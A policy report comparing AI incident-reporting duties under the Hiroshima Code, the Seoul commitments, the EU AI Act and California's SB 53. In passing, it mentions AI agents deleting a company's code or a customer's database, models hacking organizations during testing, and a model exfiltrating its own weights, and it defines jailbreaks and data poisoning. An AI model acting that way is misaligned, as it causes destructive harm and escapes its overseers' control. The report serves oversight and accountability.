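# AI Incident Reporting and Information Sharing: The Hiroshima Code, the Seoul Commitments, EU Law and California's SB 53 Compared

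## The four frameworks and why they ask for incident reports

AI incident reporting means telling an authority, or someone else in a position to act, about an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such systems, but the practice is new for general-purpose AI, the multi-use models behind chatbots and software agents. Four frameworks now set expectations for the companies that build the most capable models. The Hiroshima Code, which the Group of Seven (G7) democracies adopted in October 2023, and the Seoul commitments, which AI companies made in May 2024, are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are laws.

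All four frameworks ask for incident reports because the company that built a model usually learns of a failure first. It tests the model before release, keeps the usage logs afterward, and holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. If a thief copies the weights, or a model misbehaves in an internal test, there may be no outside witness.

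Many other failures come to light elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several that reached the news, including a $25.6 million AI-assisted fraud and an AI tool's accidental deletion of all of a company's code. But victims and journalists see the damage and rarely the cause. Almost no one except the developer can look up which version of the model was running, which safeguards were on, or whether the same thing had happened to other customers.

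Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or bad press, and it may reveal to competitors something about how a model works. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine American industries from aviation to pesticides, distinguish two goals of a reporting system: learning how to prevent the same accident from happening again, and holding someone accountable for the harm. They found that systems pursuing both are rare, because people who expect a fine for what they disclose will disclose less. They suggest building separate systems, for instance a voluntary one for learning, modeled on American aviation's, and another that takes complaints from citizens and can trigger an audit.

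Volunteers already record AI failures in public databases, the best known being the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim find that these databases lack industry backing and often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. Eight of the nine industries they examined have some reporting system beyond independent databases, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they chose industries with robust reporting. Their finding about missing details doesn't depend on that count. Better testing before release would not remove the need for incident reports, because a model can show unexpected abilities once the public has it.

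### Reporting an incident and sharing information

In an incident report, a company tells an authority what happened in a single event and how it is responding. Information sharing is broader. It includes test results, newly found weaknesses and the tricks people use to get around safeguards, and it doesn't require an incident. For example, if a company finds that its new model is unusually good at spotting security holes in software, other developers, government agencies and the public may all want to know, in different levels of detail.

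Wei and Heim use terms from safety science to make a similar distinction between a flaw, which is a condition of the system, and an incident, which is an event. A safeguard that a clever prompt can defeat is a flaw, and a fraudster who defeats it to write scam messages causes an incident. They also count an attempt that could have done harm but didn't as an incident.

In practice, the frameworks do not always separate incident reporting from information sharing. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* puts both under one heading, and its examples of what to share include evaluation reports as well as events such as attempts to circumvent safeguards. SB 53 separates the two more clearly. As the research institute LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, developers report incidents to the state when they occur,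 and the largest developers also send it quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, whether or not there has been an incident.

### The two voluntary frameworks

The G7 governments negotiated the Hiroshima Code during Japan's presidency. Their leaders welcomed the text on October 30, 2023, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and called on organizations developing advanced AI to commit to it. The code offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced AI systems. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, and companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. The drafters meant it partly as a stopgap while governments work out more enduring or more detailed rules. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) counts more than 50 endorsing countries outside the G7, though a government's endorsement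 does not by itself bind any company.

The Seoul commitments are promises that companies made at the request of the UK and South Korea, which co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published the text on May 21, 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The first 16 signatories included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East, and more organizations had joined by February 2025. According to the UK government's summary, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The commitments apply only to signatories. Soder and Prović point out that there is no oversight mechanism, so a company that breaks its promise risks little beyond its reputation.

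### Article 55 and the EU Code of Practice

EU law on this subject has two easily confused layers. The lower layer is a legal duty. The AI Act places its strictest model rules on general-purpose models whose capabilities or reach could do large-scale damage across the EU, which this report calls systemic-risk models. The working test is whether training used more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above that threshold, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

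The number of companies this threshold covers is less certain. Soder and Prović report that the drafters of the EU Code of Practice had 5 to 15 providers in mind, whereas about 33 models had crossed the threshold by July 2025. They call this a notable discrepancy, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts providers and the second counts models, and one provider can have several models. The Commission can also change the threshold.

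Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The provision is short because lawmakers kept the Act's model rules broad so that they would not go out of date. This left companies unsure what they would have to do to comply.

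The EU Code of Practice, the upper layer, supplies the missing detail. Thirteen experts led the drafting over eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the result on July 10, 2025. Its third chapter, on safety and security, covers incident reporting and applies only to systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI among the first signatories. Meta said it would not sign, but Article 55 still binds it for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market, so it must show compliance another way.

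Article 55(2) of the Act lets companies rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply, and the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* to focus its enforcement, for signatories, on whether they adhere to the code. Recital 41 of the *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so regulators do not have to assume that a company following the EU Code of Practice complies with the Act. CSET had written in July 2025, a year before the amendment, that signing did bring this presumption.

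The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or ordering a model's recall. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This later deadline matters less every month because companies replace their leading models quickly.

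### Article 73 and high-risk AI systems

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but from a different set of companies. It covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or a safety component in a regulated device. The provider may be a small firm that has never trained a large model. Providers report to a national market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists several aims for the duty, including early detection of risks and accountability. This is close to the pairing that Wei and Heim rarely found in working systems.

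Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus changed neither its text nor its date. The Omnibus did postpone Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and most of the obligations that follow. Those sections now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes August 2, 2026 as the date on which everything not postponed began to apply. On that reading, Article 73 already applies.

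In effect, however, the start of the reporting obligation did move. Until the classification rules apply, it is hard to see which systems would legally count as high-risk, and without such systems the duty on their providers binds no one. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law this way in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start of the reporting obligation itself. This seems the better reading, though an official answer would help. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus, the final version had still not appeared. The Commission did publish a reporting template for systemic-risk models in November 2025.

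The amended Act also limits which systems Article 73 will cover and redirects some of the reports. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Where the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will generally report to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the national authority. A model developer that sells its own hiring tool could therefore report to the AI Office under both articles. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those for critical infrastructure and those in regulated products.

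### SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the newest of the four. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers, regardless of revenue, must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

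Under these thresholds, LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers on January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. This count is best treated as a minimum because it depends on what outsiders know about the computing power behind each model, and it describes only the law's first month. SB 53 also partly addresses the risk that companies won't report incidents. According to LawAI, an employee with reasonable cause to believe the company failed to report a critical safety incident can tell the authorities, and California law protects that employee from retaliation.

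Outside these four frameworks, China has required generative AI providers since August 2023 to open channels for users' complaints and report illegal content to the government, as Wei and Heim note.

| Framework | Legal force | Covered companies | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Voluntary | Any organization developing the most advanced AI systems; no numerical threshold | October 30, 2023 |
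| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Companies that signed: 16 at first, more by February 2025 | May 21, 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding; the EU Code of Practice is an optional way to comply | Providers of systemic-risk models, in practice those above 10^25 training operations | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| SB 53 | Binding | Frontier developers (above 10^26 training operations); extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2026 |

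## What the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments ask companies to share

Of the two voluntary frameworks, only the Hiroshima Code asks companies to report incidents, and it does so in such loose terms that it is hard to say what would count as ignoring the request. The Seoul commitments are about how a company manages risk. They don't mention incident reporting, so a company could keep all of them without ever reporting an incident.

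### Actions 2 and 4 of the Hiroshima Code

The Hiroshima Code lists eleven "actions" for developers, two of which deal with incidents. Under Action 2, a company should monitor its deployed system for "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" and respond to what it finds. The G7 also encourages companies to keep records of reported incidents and to consider rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses, for instance through bug bounties (payments for reporting a flaw). Apart from a suggestion that companies work with others to fix problems, Action 2 is about information that a company receives or keeps.

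The title of Action 4 calls on companies to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", but the word "incidents" does not appear again in the text. Only one of its examples of what to share, attempts to get around safeguards, clearly describes events.

| Passage | What companies should share or record | With whom | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 | Records of reported incidents | No outside recipient | "Encouraged"; "appropriate documentation" |
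| Action 2 | Ways to report vulnerabilities to the company | Open to "a diverse set of stakeholders" | "Where appropriate" |
| Action 4 | Evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards | Industry, governments, civil society and academia | "Work towards"; "as appropriate" |
| Action 4 | "Relevant information" | The public | Protection of intellectual property |
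| Action 4 | The same information | "Relevant public authorities" | "As appropriate"; protection of intellectual property |

The qualifiers matter because each company decides what is appropriate. The sentence about informing public authorities includes "as appropriate" but the one about informing the public does not, so, read literally, the request to tell the government is weaker. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since an earlier "as appropriate" seems to cover all sharing under Action 4, but nothing in the text suggests that companies should put authorities ahead of the public.

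Some of the looseness is justified. A company that finds its model can help design a biological weapon should not send the full evaluation report to every university and journalist who asks. The G7 also wrote the code for organizations of every size, in countries with different laws, and asks them to act in proportion to the risk. But a rule that named one confidential recipient would address the danger of publishing too much without leaving the company to decide whether to tell anyone.

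The code also does not define an incident, whereas the EU AI Act and SB 53 each define a reportable event. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's database, and engineers restore it from a backup an hour later. One developer might publish an account of what went wrong, another might tell only the customer, and a third might decide that nothing worth reporting had happened. All three could claim to follow the Hiroshima Code, and it would be hard to prove any of them wrong.

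The code also sets no deadline and prescribes no form, so a company could follow it by publishing a blog post a year after an incident. Nor does it name an authority, so a developer in the United States that wanted to inform the "relevant public authorities" would first have to work out which agency to contact.

One advantage of the lack of a definition is that Action 4 does not make sharing depend on harm. It includes "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" among the things to share, so a company that discovers an alarming ability in an unreleased model has something to share under the Hiroshima Code even if no one has been hurt.

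### The Seoul transparency pledge

The UK government's text of the Seoul commitments sets out three outcomes for companies. To meet the first, companies assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they will do if a model reaches one. The second is accountability inside the company, which includes giving people the responsibility and resources to keep those promises. The third is transparency toward outsiders, where a reporting duty would most naturally belong.

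In the main transparency pledge, companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out their commitments on risk and accountability. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Working instructions for defeating a safeguard clearly fall under the first exception, because publishing them would help attackers. The commercial exception is harder to apply because it requires weighing a company's trade secrets against the public's interest, and the text leaves that judgment to the company.

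A company should still give trusted actors the more detailed information that it cannot publish. The text names only the company's home government and any body that government appoints, and here too the words "as appropriate" soften the promise. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. If one of their models did serious damage in France, the pledge would not clearly require them to tell the French government.

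The text of the pledge does not require companies to report incidents. It covers their methods for managing risk, and a company could publish an accurate account of those methods every year while leaving out every failure. A duty to report is still a fair reading of the pledge's spirit, because companies promise to keep risks below their thresholds and to be open about how they do so. If a safeguard fails and people get hurt, a company that stays silent gives the public a false picture of how well it is keeping its word.

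Signatories also affirm a list of current best practices, two of which come closer to incident reporting. One is to work toward information sharing, but the text does not specify what information or with whom. The other is to give outsiders an incentive to find and report problems and vulnerabilities. Those reports go to the company, as they do under Action 2 of the Hiroshima Code, and the company has not promised to pass them on.

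Under the Seoul commitments, each company promises to publish a safety framework that sets out its risk thresholds and planned responses, and to be reasonably open about following it. The commitments don't require companies to report incidents, but if a journalist or customer uncovers one, outsiders can compare what the company did with what it had said it would do.

### The OECD's questionnaire and two companies' answers

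When the G7 issued the Hiroshima Code, it also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organizations follow it. It later gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that organizations fill in voluntarily and are supposed to update every year, and it publishes the answers in full. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an evaluation that the Brookings Institution published, counted 39 questions and 24 submissions by late November 2025. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

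The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has eight questions that mention incidents. They cover how an organization discovers and handles incidents, whether it learns from other organizations' incident reports, and whether outsiders can report problems to it. The questions closest to Action 4 cover whether the organization keeps internal records of its response, how it shares what it learned, and whether it reports "incident-related information publicly".

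The questionnaire covers whether a company has a procedure, not how many incidents it had or what happened in any of them. A company that had ten serious incidents in a year could answer all 39 questions truthfully without mentioning any of the incidents. The OECD has a separate document for describing individual events, its common reporting framework for AI incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first answers on April 15, 2025. Both answered yes when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organizations, to identify risks. Their answers otherwise have little in common.

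OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company logs and investigates significant incidents, reviews each for its root cause, documents the lessons for the relevant teams, and keeps the records for audits. OpenAI also reports that, "when appropriate", it contacts customers, partners and researchers directly, makes legally required disclosures to regulators, and posts publicly about incidents with a broader impact. The Hiroshima Code uses much the same qualifier. OpenAI's answer does not define a significant incident or give a timeframe for telling anyone outside the company.

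Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most of the incident questions by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The one specific fact it adds about sharing incident information is that Anthropic had signed an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to the annex by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's submission was 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, the longest of the first round.

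OpenAI's answer is more useful because readers at least learn from it what happens inside the company after an incident. Anthropic's may lead to just as much detail, but only on pages that the company can rewrite at any time. Bogen and colleagues criticize the general practice of relying on such pages, which makes it hard to compare companies or see what changed from year to year. They also noticed that, paradoxically, some of the companies with the most resources and under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed new reports on October 2, 2026, so the answers discussed here describe their practice in early 2025.

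Bogen and colleagues found most answers in the 24 submissions "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organizations did not separate what they already do from what they plan to do, and few gave numbers. This is partly because many questions ask whether an organization does something without asking what exactly it does. The researchers also surveyed the AI community, and about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the questionnaire but didn't know it in detail. This limits how much public pressure the answers can create.

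The OECD drew a more positive conclusion from the first 20 reports. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes a spread of incident response plans and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". This conclusion relies on what organizations wrote about themselves, and stating a willingness to share is much easier than sharing. The internal benefit is more believable. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what among their technical, legal and executive teams, which a company needs to know during an incident.

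The OECD does little to check the answers. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the organization is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD may remove an organization from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its answers. This is a mild penalty, and it depends on someone else discovering the problem.

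In May 2026 the OECD released a second version, with different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI. The OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organizations had pledged to use it. Separate questions should make answers easier to compare, which would address one of the main complaints about the first round. But the OECD still publishes submissions without reviewing them, and warns that a listing does not certify that an organization follows the Hiroshima Code.

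### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The agreement that Anthropic cited is the nearest thing to a working channel for what Action 4 describes. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they signed it in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), anything that members share must belong to one of three categories:

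- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws.** These could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats.** These involve unauthorized access to a model or manipulation of it. A member might pass on the identity of a likely attacker, the route the attacker used, or technical traces that would help others spot the same attack.
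- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The forum also limits what recipients may do with the information. It permits nine uses, all of which must serve safety or security, including building better safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. Without such limits, a company would hesitate to describe a weakness to its closest competitors. The forum also had to make sure the exchange complies with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

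The categories describe knowledge that could help another company protect itself, and they leave out many harmful events. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice because of an ordinary error, the case would probably not fit any of them. The theft of a model would fit because it reveals something about the attacker. Under the current agreement, the company would share that information with its competitors but not with the public or any government. The Frontier Model Forum says it is exploring ways to share with governments and wants to bring in more companies. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

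The forum calls its first year promising and credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gives no examples, so the claim is hard to assess. The arrangement requires some secrecy, because a detailed success story might reveal a weakness that attackers could still exploit elsewhere. But the forum could publish how many warnings its members exchanged, or the typical time from discovery to warning, without helping attackers.

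### What the Future of Life Institute's index found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an index that compares the leading companies' safety practices. In the late 2025 edition, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) has the entry "No information found" for Meta, both on a framework for reporting serious incidents and on commitments to notify governments. Meta did publish quarterly reports on its social media platforms, including on influence operations it had disrupted, but the institute found no equivalent for its most advanced AI models. Meta had also signed the Frontier Model Forum agreement, but the institute concluded that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

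Such an entry means only that the institute found nothing public; Meta may well have had an internal procedure. The edition also appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it reflects what companies disclosed when no American law required them to report.

Other companies had made promises to governments, but these depended on what a model could do. In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than a level the company calls ASL-2. Google DeepMind "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a material risk that the company has not mitigated. Such warnings are valuable because they may reach a government before anything goes wrong, but a company could keep either promise in full without reporting a theft or an accident.

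### The case for voluntary sharing and the case against it

Voluntary sharing can cover far more than a law can. A law has to define which events must be reported, and events outside that definition go unreported. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels for this reason. It also warns that if lawmakers widen their definitions to catch everything, regulators may get so many reports that they miss the important ones. The forum represents companies that would have to file those reports, so it has an interest in narrow definitions, but the problem it describes is real.

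A voluntary warning can also be fast. If an engineer discovers a jailbreak that probably works on every company's models, but no one has used it to do harm yet, there may be nothing to report under a law that requires reports only after harm. With an agreement already in place, the engineer's company can warn the others the same afternoon, before anyone understands why the jailbreak works and without lawyers debating whether it meets a legal threshold. Companies may also be more candid when a disclosure cannot lead to a fine, as Wei and Heim found in other industries. Companies do sometimes volunteer embarrassing news. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). But SB 53 and the EU AI Act were both in force by then, so this example doesn't show that companies would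 disclose such incidents without legal pressure.

Under the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are sharing information about incidents. A company that reports nothing for a year may have had no incidents, or it may have kept quiet about them. Because sharing is voluntary, a company that does warn others could also wait a year to do so.

Participation is also uneven. The 24 submissions that Bogen and colleagues list from the OECD's first round include one from a preparatory school in South Korea, but none from Meta or xAI. The Frontier Model Forum's members do not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Ranking companies by their disclosures might pressure absent companies to take part, but participants in the OECD's first round strongly opposed rankings, saying they would penalize honesty. They have a point, because a company that disclosed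 its incidents would look worse than a competitor that hid a larger number.

These objections are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. If a jailbreak works on everyone's models, the company that finds it loses little by warning the others and may later get a useful warning in return. But if a company discloses a theft of its model weights, or an accident caused by its own carelessness, it alone suffers the harm from disclosure, while most of the benefit goes to others. Voluntary sharing is therefore likely to work best for weaknesses that companies have in common and worst for the incidents that a company would most like to hide.

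The forum wants to keep its channel separate from legal reporting. Companies would probably tell each other less if telling a competitor about a weakness could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. But the separation also means that six competing companies could all know about a dangerous weakness in their models while no public authority does.

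## What counts as a serious incident under EU law

Unlike the Hiroshima Code, the EU AI Act defines the event that a company must report. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. An event that causes none of these harms is not a serious incident, however alarming it is. The definition suits developers of large models poorly, and many of its terms are vague. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from companies, which find it hard to build a reporting procedure around terms the Act leaves undefined.

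The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is the most detailed official explanation of "serious incident". It covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes systemic-risk models. But Articles 55 and 73 both use the term, so the draft is still good evidence of how the Commission understands it. No final version appears to exist yet, and the draft is unfinished, with several lists ending in placeholder dots and one sentence breaking off after a colon.

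### The event and the causal link

The Act does not define "incident", but the Commission's draft guidance describes one as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction occurs when a function does not work as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission considers the difference minor. Its examples of both are modest, such as a wrong classification, a large drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. Such faults are common, so in practice whether one is reportable depends on the harm that results.

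Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into the definition in Article 3(49). If a criminal asks a model for a convincing scam message and the model writes one, "malfunction" seems the wrong word, because the model did what the user asked. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, would cover the case because it includes harm from the "use" of a system, a word Article 3(49) does not contain. However, the Commission would count harm from misuse the provider could reasonably have foreseen, and exclude only unexpected uses and user errors. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee a great deal of misuse and tests for much of it before release, so a safeguard's failure to stop a foreseeable scam is probably an incident in the Commission's sense.

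The Commission proposes a but-for test, under which an incident causes harm if the harm, in the form it took, would not have happened without the incident, or probably would not have. The causal link can be indirect, and a human decision in between does not break it. For example, if a system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient is harmed, the system indirectly caused the harm.

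This test is easier to apply to an AI that reads medical scans than to a chatbot. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user and the user dies, no one can know for certain whether the user would have died anyway. An attacker who got malware from a model might have written it alone a month later. The test's reference to the form the harm took helps little with the suicide, but it does help with the malware, since a later attack on a different victim would be a different harm.

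The test can also be too broad. A hospital programmer might use a chatbot to write part of a scheduling program, and a year later an error in that code might delay an ambulance. The delay would not have happened without the chatbot's mistake, but few people would expect the model's developer to report it, or even to hear of it. The draft guidance has no example involving a general-purpose model, so it is hard to tell which cases like this the Commission would count.

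### The four harms

| Harm in Article 3(49) | The Commission's reading in the draft guidance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, temporary or permanent impairment, and mental illness that keeps someone from normal daily activities | A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user ends up in hospital |
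| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Both conditions must hold; rebuilding, years-long replacement times or the permanent loss of essential records indicate irreversibility | An AI agent sends faulty commands that wreck a power substation |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity |
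| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that can no longer serve its purpose; for the environment, the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage | An AI controller at a chemical plant releases waste into a river |

The word "irreversible" excludes many serious disruptions. If a faulty AI system cut off a whole country's electricity for a day and engineers then fully restored it, the AI system's provider would have to report the outage only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as a death. The power company might still have to report it under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, which covers incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption. In the draft guidance, the Commission explains that such an event is also a serious incident under the AI Act only if an AI system caused it and the disruption can't be undone.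 A cyberattack can meet this test without physical damage, for example by destroying patient records that no backup can restore.

Under the Act, harm to health, property or the environment must be serious to count, as must disruption of infrastructure, but the third harm, infringement of rights, has no such requirement. Read literally, the Act would make one unlawful rejection by a hiring tool a serious incident. The Commission argues for a narrower reading, because the duty as a whole concerns serious incidents and authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. It would count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights).

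The concern about a flood of reports is reasonable, but the Commission is adding the word "serious", which lawmakers left out. By contrast, the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, otherwise very close to Article 3(49), requires a "serious" violation of rights. Requiring infringements to be "on a large scale" departs even further from the Act's text. If a face recognition error put one innocent person in jail for six months, the infringement would be grave but not large in scale. A court might accept the seriousness requirement but reject the one about scale.

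The Commission's test for harm to property seems designed for machines and buildings. The cost of the damage is "not decisive", yet it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. It is unclear how this applies to software that a company wrote itself, which has no purchase price. The draft guidance also leaves unclear whether money lost to AI-assisted fraud counts as harm to property, although fraud is among the most common ways criminals profit from AI.

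### A definition for systems and a duty for models

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident for AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds the providers of models. A model is the trained component that produces the output, and a system is the product that contains it, such as a chatbot with its interface, tools and filters. The Commission acknowledges in its draft that the Act defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems".

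Taken literally, the definition would mean a model by itself can never have a serious incident, so its provider would have something to report only when a system built on it fails. This may make little difference for a company that sells both a model and the chatbot built on it. It would matter if a model did harm outside any finished product, for instance during development.

The European Commission rejects the literal reading. Its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how it would apply the rules on models, treat any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that leads to one of the four harms as a serious incident under those rules. In effect, the Commission replaces "system" with "model" in the definition and leaves the rest unchanged.

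The Commission's reading is very likely to prevail, partly because the Act's preamble supports it. In the text on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, the provider's duty begins when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital can't create a duty on its own, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions. The literal reading would also leave Article 55 with oddly little effect, since the article is entirely about models. The European Union didn't correct the definition in 2026, when the Digital Omnibus changed others in Article 3, but this is weak evidence against the Commission's reading because the Omnibus was meant to simplify the Act and mostly concerned high-risk systems.

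### Stolen weights and other security breaches

A theft of model weights is harder to classify. Suppose someone copies the weights of a systemic-risk model but, as far as anyone knows, has not used them. No one has died or fallen ill, and no critical infrastructure has failed. The theft also does not clearly count as harm to property, because the developer's own copy works as well as before. It therefore seems to fall outside Article 3(49), even though the thief can now run a powerful model without the developer's safeguards.

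The EU Code of Practice does mention this event. Its safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets deadlines for initial reports in Measure 9.3. The measure sorts events into four groups, three of which repeat harms from Article 3(49). The fourth is a "serious cybersecurity breach", such as a cyberattack or the exfiltration of model weights. Exfiltration can be carried out by an outsider or by the model itself, and unauthorized access to weights in secure storage can be enough to count. But under the chapter's glossary, the Act takes priority for any term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident".

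The two passages would be consistent if signatories agreed to report more than the Act requires. Companies can promise more than the law requires, and a deadline for reporting breaches would be strange if no one had to report them. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and stolen weights clearly matter for that. On this reading, OpenAI should report a theft because it signed, but Meta need not because it didn't. If OpenAI didn't report a theft, it would break its promise and weaken its evidence of compliance, but it would not necessarily break the Act.

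The glossary supports a stricter reading, in which a breach counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. On this reading, Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and doesn't change what counts as one. The separate entry for breaches would still have some use, because it would require earlier reporting of, for example, property damage that resulted from a breach. But a company could then wait until a thief had caused one of those harms before telling the AI Office, when a warning would be too late to help.

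The European Commission goes further than either reading. It considers that Article 55 itself covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including the theft of a model's parameters (weights). If this is right, Meta has the same duty as OpenAI. The Commission reasons that a breach may affect two other duties in Article 55(1), which require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks (text reproduced in SpringLex, 2024).

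This is the most sensible policy of the three, but it has the least support in the text. Lawmakers could have added breaches to the definition's closed list of harms, but they didn't. A theft's effect on a company's other duties explains why the AI Office would want to know about it, but doesn't make it a serious incident. The Commission itself seems to treat breaches as a special case, since it states its view on them first and then applies the four harms to everything else.

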